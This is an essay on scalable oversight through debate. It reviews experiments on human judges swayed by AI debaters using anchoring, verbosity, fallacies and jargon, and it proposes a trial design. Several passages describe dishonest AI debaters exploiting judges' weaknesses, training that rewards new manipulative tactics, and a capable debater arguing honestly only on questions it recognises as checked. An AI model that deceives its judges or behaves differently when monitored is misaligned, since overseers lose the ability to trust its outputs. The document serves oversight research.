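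The judges could also learn about GPT-4 during the experiment, because they saw the right answer after every session and discussed AI debaters in their group meetings. Their results therefore reflect both their practice on human debates and what they learned about GPT-4. To separate the two, researchers could show the same GPT-4 debates to new judges. If the new judges also got 78% right, that would suggest that months of practice on human debates had not helped against GPT-4.

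Some of what the judges learned was how to spot habits of GPT-4, such as giving away the right answer in a summary of the story. Training a model to win debates would soon remove these habits, and a judge who keeps looking for such slips may then do worse than one who never learned about them. Suppose GPT-4 appears to slip in 60% of dishonest consultancies and 10% of honest ones. When a judge sees no slip, the chance that the consultant is honest rises from 50% to 69%. If a later model appears to slip in 10% of cases whether or not it is honest, the chance stays at 50%, but a judge who still relies on the old pattern will report 69%.

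Michael and colleagues warn developers against using only models trained for honesty as the dishonest debaters. If they do, some successful ways of lying may first appear in far more capable systems, before honest debaters have learned to answer them. The warning applies equally to human judges who have practised only on debates where the dishonest debater was a model trained for honesty.

People pick up a particular persuader's habits quickly. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid people to answer ten two-choice questions while chatting with a partner. For each question, the partner was randomly assigned to push the right or the wrong answer. People accepted 46% of the wrong answers that Claude 3.5 Sonnet pushed and 35% of those that human partners pushed, although the human partners earned money for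 succeeding. Claude's influence faded over the ten questions, but the human partners' influence did not. It is unclear how much of this decline came from better judgment, since people who merely became more doubtful would accept fewer of the right answers too.

### Four manipulations in detective stories

Liu and colleagues at Brown University tested judges on tactics they had not been warned about. The debates were about four short detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one language model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect whom readers of the story had often blamed. Each side made three speeches using only facts from the story, and the judges never saw the story itself. In one story, a diamond necklace disappears during a party. One side correctly accuses a guest whose pointed heels left marks in the carpet, and the other accuses a colonel with large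 coat pockets.

The researchers then rewrote one side's later speeches to exploit a known weakness in human judgment, and left the other side's speeches alone. They used four manipulations:

- Anchoring: the speaker keeps returning to the facts from its opening speech and treats them as the frame for everything else.
- Verbosity: the speaker uses many more words and details than the argument needs.
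- Fallacies: the speaker relies on a flawed form of reasoning, such as pretending that there are only two possibilities.
- Jargon: the speaker uses legal or forensic language to sound more expert.

The researchers used each manipulation as often for the side accusing the culprit as for the side accusing the innocent suspect. This produced 64 manipulated debates, plus a plain version of each story. They kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the manipulated side and none away from it, so the versions they tested on people already had some power to persuade.

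Before the real debate, everyone judged the same practice debate. It had four speeches and, based on the reading timers, only about 160 words, compared with 600 to 850 in the real debates. Immediately afterward, judges learned the correct answer and read an explanation of how to compare the two sides' evidence and reasoning. They received no feedback on the real debate but earned an extra 50 cents if their verdict was correct. The researchers asked about biased arguments only after the verdict, to avoid putting judges on their guard. After exclusions, 369 people remained, each with one verdict.

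Verdicts shifted by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used a manipulation (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). When the first speaker used a manipulation, 67% of judges sided with the first speaker, compared with 50% when the second speaker used one. The average shift is half of this gap of about 17 points.

The separate estimates were 11.1 points for verbosity, 9.2 for anchoring, 7.2 for jargon and 7.1 for fallacies. None was statistically significant, because only about 75 people judged each kind. The experiment is evidence that such manipulations work as a group, but it can't show which of them a course should cover first.

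In the plain debates, 71% of judges sided with the first speaker and 29% with the second. Manipulation raised the second speaker's share to 50% but did not help the first speaker, whose share went from 71% to 67%. Only 72 people judged plain debates, so this difference may be due to chance. It may also mean that these tactics mainly help a side that would otherwise lose.

Judges were right only about 51% of the time, with or without manipulation. The manipulations couldn't lower average accuracy much, since they helped the correct side as often as they hurt it. Speaking order mattered more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. The most confident judges were right less than half the time.

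### Did noticing the trick help?

The 88 judges who later identified the manipulated side had chosen it less often than the other judges had (48% against 63%). This is only a correlation, and the verdict could have influenced the identification. Judges were asked which side was more biased after they gave their verdict, and someone who has just rejected a side has a reason to call it the more biased one.

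Other results from the same experiment also make noticing manipulation look less useful. Among people who had read a plain debate, 49% reported some bias, compared with 55% of those who had read a manipulated one, so most of these reports had little to do with the manipulations. People who said they were familiar with the type of manipulation in their debate followed it just as often as people who were not. The 88 people who identified the manipulated side were no more accurate about the culprit than the rest (52% against 51%). That last result is less discouraging because, in an experiment where honest and dishonest sides use manipulation equally, even a judge who ignores it completely gains nothing in average accuracy. Ignoring manipulation would improve accuracy only where liars use it more than honest debaters do.

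The other hopeful finding is that judges who relied mainly on physical evidence were right more often. Of the 242 judges whose written explanations Liu and colleagues analysed, 56 did so, and 77% of them were right, compared with 46% of the others. This is also a correlation, and the difficulty of the stories explains some of it. All but three of the 56 had judged one of the two easiest stories. In one of these, about a missing quarterback, judges who relied on physical evidence did somewhat worse than the others (63% against 76%). In the necklace story they did far better (85% against 25%), because the heel marks were the decisive clue. Looking for physical evidence is good advice when the answer depends on a physical clue, but a judge can't know beforehand whether it does. Judges who relied on physical evidence also sided with the manipulated speaker 69% of the time, so relying on it didn't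 visibly protect them from the manipulations.

The experiment does not measure the effect of practice, because everyone had the same practice round. Without it, the shift might have been 15 points or the same 8.6. The experiment does show that people are still open to manipulation after one short practice debate with an explained answer, though ten hours of practice might work better.

### Debaters that search for what the judge misses

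Liu and colleagues chose four manipulations in advance and told the models to use them. A debater in training doesn't need such instructions, because training reinforces whatever wins. If judges have learned to distrust jargon but still accept false analogies, the debater will come to use less jargon and more false analogies. It can also learn tactics that neither the developers nor the people who wrote the judges' course had thought of.

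A course that teaches judges to resist certain tactics therefore changes the tactics they will face, because the debaters that remain are those that win in other ways. Google DeepMind researchers' experiments with AI judges support this expectation, since models trained to satisfy a fixed judge learned to exploit its errors.

The closest evidence on human judges comes from lie detection. In earlier research, people who judged honesty directly were right 50% to 52% of the time, but people who rated only how detailed a story was could separate true stories from invented ones with 65% to 70% accuracy. Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025), in *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, had a language model rewrite invented stories to convince human readers and left true ones unchanged. The detail ratings no longer separated the two (differences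 of −0.07 and −0.04 standard deviations). They still did when the rewriting was not aimed at human readers (0.30 and 0.36).

The rule failed because it relied on something a liar can easily change. A judge who accepts no claim about a story without a verified quotation is harder to fool, because a dishonest debater has to find real lines that mislead rather than just write differently. Long stories contain such lines, as the one about Venn's sacks shows, but the debater has fewer options, and the opponent can answer by quoting the next sentence. Practice in demanding evidence should therefore stay useful for longer than practice in recognising styles, though no experiment has compared the two.

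Most trials of training, including those on inoculation and lie detection, use a fixed set of test items. These trials can show that people resist a tactic in its current form, but not that they will resist the new tactics that replace it.

### No answer key in real use

Outcome feedback needs an answer key, which real questions don't have, so researchers can't use it to keep correcting judges on those questions as the debaters change.

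The loss is made worse because judges stop being corrected at about the time the tactics begin to change. A practised judge who falls for a new tactic on a practice question finds out within minutes. On a real question, the wrong verdict looks like any other, so it goes into the training data and the debater is rewarded for the tactic. The judge may even become more confident after finding the argument convincing.

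As a partial substitute, developers could mix questions with known answers into the real ones and keep giving judges feedback on the former. This would catch a new tactic if debaters used it on both kinds of question, but a capable debater might recognise the questions with known answers, which will often be older or easier, and argue honestly on them. Another partial substitute is to wait for events to settle some questions, as forecasting tournaments do, though a debater can change a great deal in the months before the answer is known.

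A third possibility is to have experts with plenty of time work out the answers to a sample of real questions. Experts make mistakes too, and mistakes they share with judges do more harm than random ones. If their answer key is wrong on a random 10% of questions, judges get some misleading feedback but can still learn from the rest. If the errors are instead on the 10% where experts and judges share a misconception, the key will mark judges correct whenever a debater misleads them by exploiting it, and training will strengthen the error that makes judge hacking possible.

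A judge's accuracy during training matters less than their accuracy after the feedback stops and the tactics change. Researchers can test this later accuracy directly in an experiment by withholding the answers and leaving some tactics out of training.

### A trial that would settle the matter

Such a trial could use written debates about stories that the judges haven't read, so that everyone judges the same material. It would go roughly as follows:

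1. Researchers assign people at random to four groups. One group receives feedback after each practice debate, one receives instruction in spotting tactics, one receives both, and one receives neither. The last group judges the same practice debates without seeing the answers and reads something neutral in place of the instruction.
2. The practice debates and the instruction cover only some tactics, say jargon and misleading quotation. Others, such as anchoring and dodged questions, stay out of the training entirely. Different participants have different tactics withheld, because a tactic might otherwise look hard to transfer to when it is simply hard to resist.
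3. Everyone then judges new debates without feedback. Some contain practised tactics, some contain withheld ones, and some contain none. The true side and the false side use each tactic equally often, and each speaks first equally often.
4. Part of the test uses debates by a model that did not appear in the practice.
5. Weeks or months later, everyone judges another set of new debates, again without feedback.

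Researchers are most likely to leave out the equal use of tactics by both sides, since it seems odd to make the honest debater manipulative. The invented figures below show why it is needed. In them, judges are right in 60% of plain debates, and a tactic moves verdicts nine percentage points towards whoever uses it. Each cell gives the share of right verdicts.

| What the judges learned | Practised tactic, false side uses it | Practised tactic, true side uses it | Withheld tactic, false side uses it | Withheld tactic, true side uses it |
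|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51% | 69% | 51% | 69% |
| To vote against the practised tactics | 69% | 51% | 51% | 69% |
| To ignore the practised tactics | 60% | 60% | 51% | 69% |
| To ignore manipulation in general | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| To weigh evidence better, though tactics still sway them | 66% | 84% | 66% | 84% |

If only the false side used tactics, judges who had learned to vote against jargon would seem to have improved by 18 points. But they would have replaced one error with another, because they would now vote against an honest debater with a technical case. Average accuracy is 60% in each of the first four rows, so it doesn't reveal the difference either. Only the separate columns show whether judges learned to punish a tactic, to ignore it, or to ignore others like it.

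The last row would be the best result for most purposes, although these judges could still be manipulated. A trial that measured only the shift towards the manipulated side, as Liu and colleagues did in their main analysis, would show no benefit from the judges' training.

Comparing so many cells requires many judges, since even a single comparison of feedback with no feedback needs close to 500 verdicts per group to detect a gain of six points. People also drop out before a delayed test. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026), a study of training people to recognise AI-generated faces, 524 people took part in the main experiment and 342 in the follow-up five months later. At that dropout rate, researchers would have to recruit about 50% more people than they need at the end, and check that dropouts were equally common in all four groups.

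This trial would not include a search for new tactics, because researchers would choose the withheld ones themselves. A second stage could add that search. After the training, debaters would write many versions of each argument, and a sample of judges from each group would decide which versions worked best. The rest of each group would then judge debates made from the versions its sample chose. The search has to run separately for trained and untrained judges, because if both groups faced only debates selected to fool the untrained judges, the trained judges would seem harder to fool than they are. If the trained judges still did better against arguments selected to fool them, that would be strong evidence for training.

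### Has anyone run it?

As of early December 2026, no published trial appears to combine these features, or even to randomly assign debate judges to training and then test them on tactics the training did not cover. A few recent experiments include parts of this design.

*Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) is the closest study on feedback. People saw pairs of texts, one written by a person and one by an AI model, and had to say which was which, a choice between two options like a debate verdict. Those who received feedback were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who did not. Several people without feedback were consistently wrong, probably because they had settled on a bad rule and had no way of finding out. Nobody who received feedback was consistently wrong. This is encouraging for debate, where consistent errors do the most damage, but the texts were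 not arguments, and no opponent was trying to exploit the readers' rules.

Two other experiments tested whether instruction helps people resist persuasive AI systems. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans discuss political topics with a chatbot that was trying to change their minds. A randomly chosen group first read a short warning that such models can have motives to persuade and may present only one side. Without the warning, opinions moved by about eight points on a 100-point scale. The warning cut this by roughly half, and also telling people which way the chatbot would argue had no measurable further effect.

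*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested a longer lesson, in which people played the part of a language model being trained. A comparison group watched a video on the history of AI. All 274 participants then talked with a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, asked for money without giving a cause, or recommended a hotel. The lesson lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42%. People who took it agreed less often in every scenario, including the charity appeal, which looks more like general resistance than better judgment. But among those who paid, people who had taken the lesson gave more to the charity and less to the chatbot that gave no cause.

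Neither experiment had a right answer for people to find, so the results cannot show whether people became better at judging arguments or only more doubtful. Orchinik and Rand say further work should look for ways to make people more discerning, not just more skeptical. The persuasion also came right after the warning or lesson, and the chatbots did not adapt to people who had received one.
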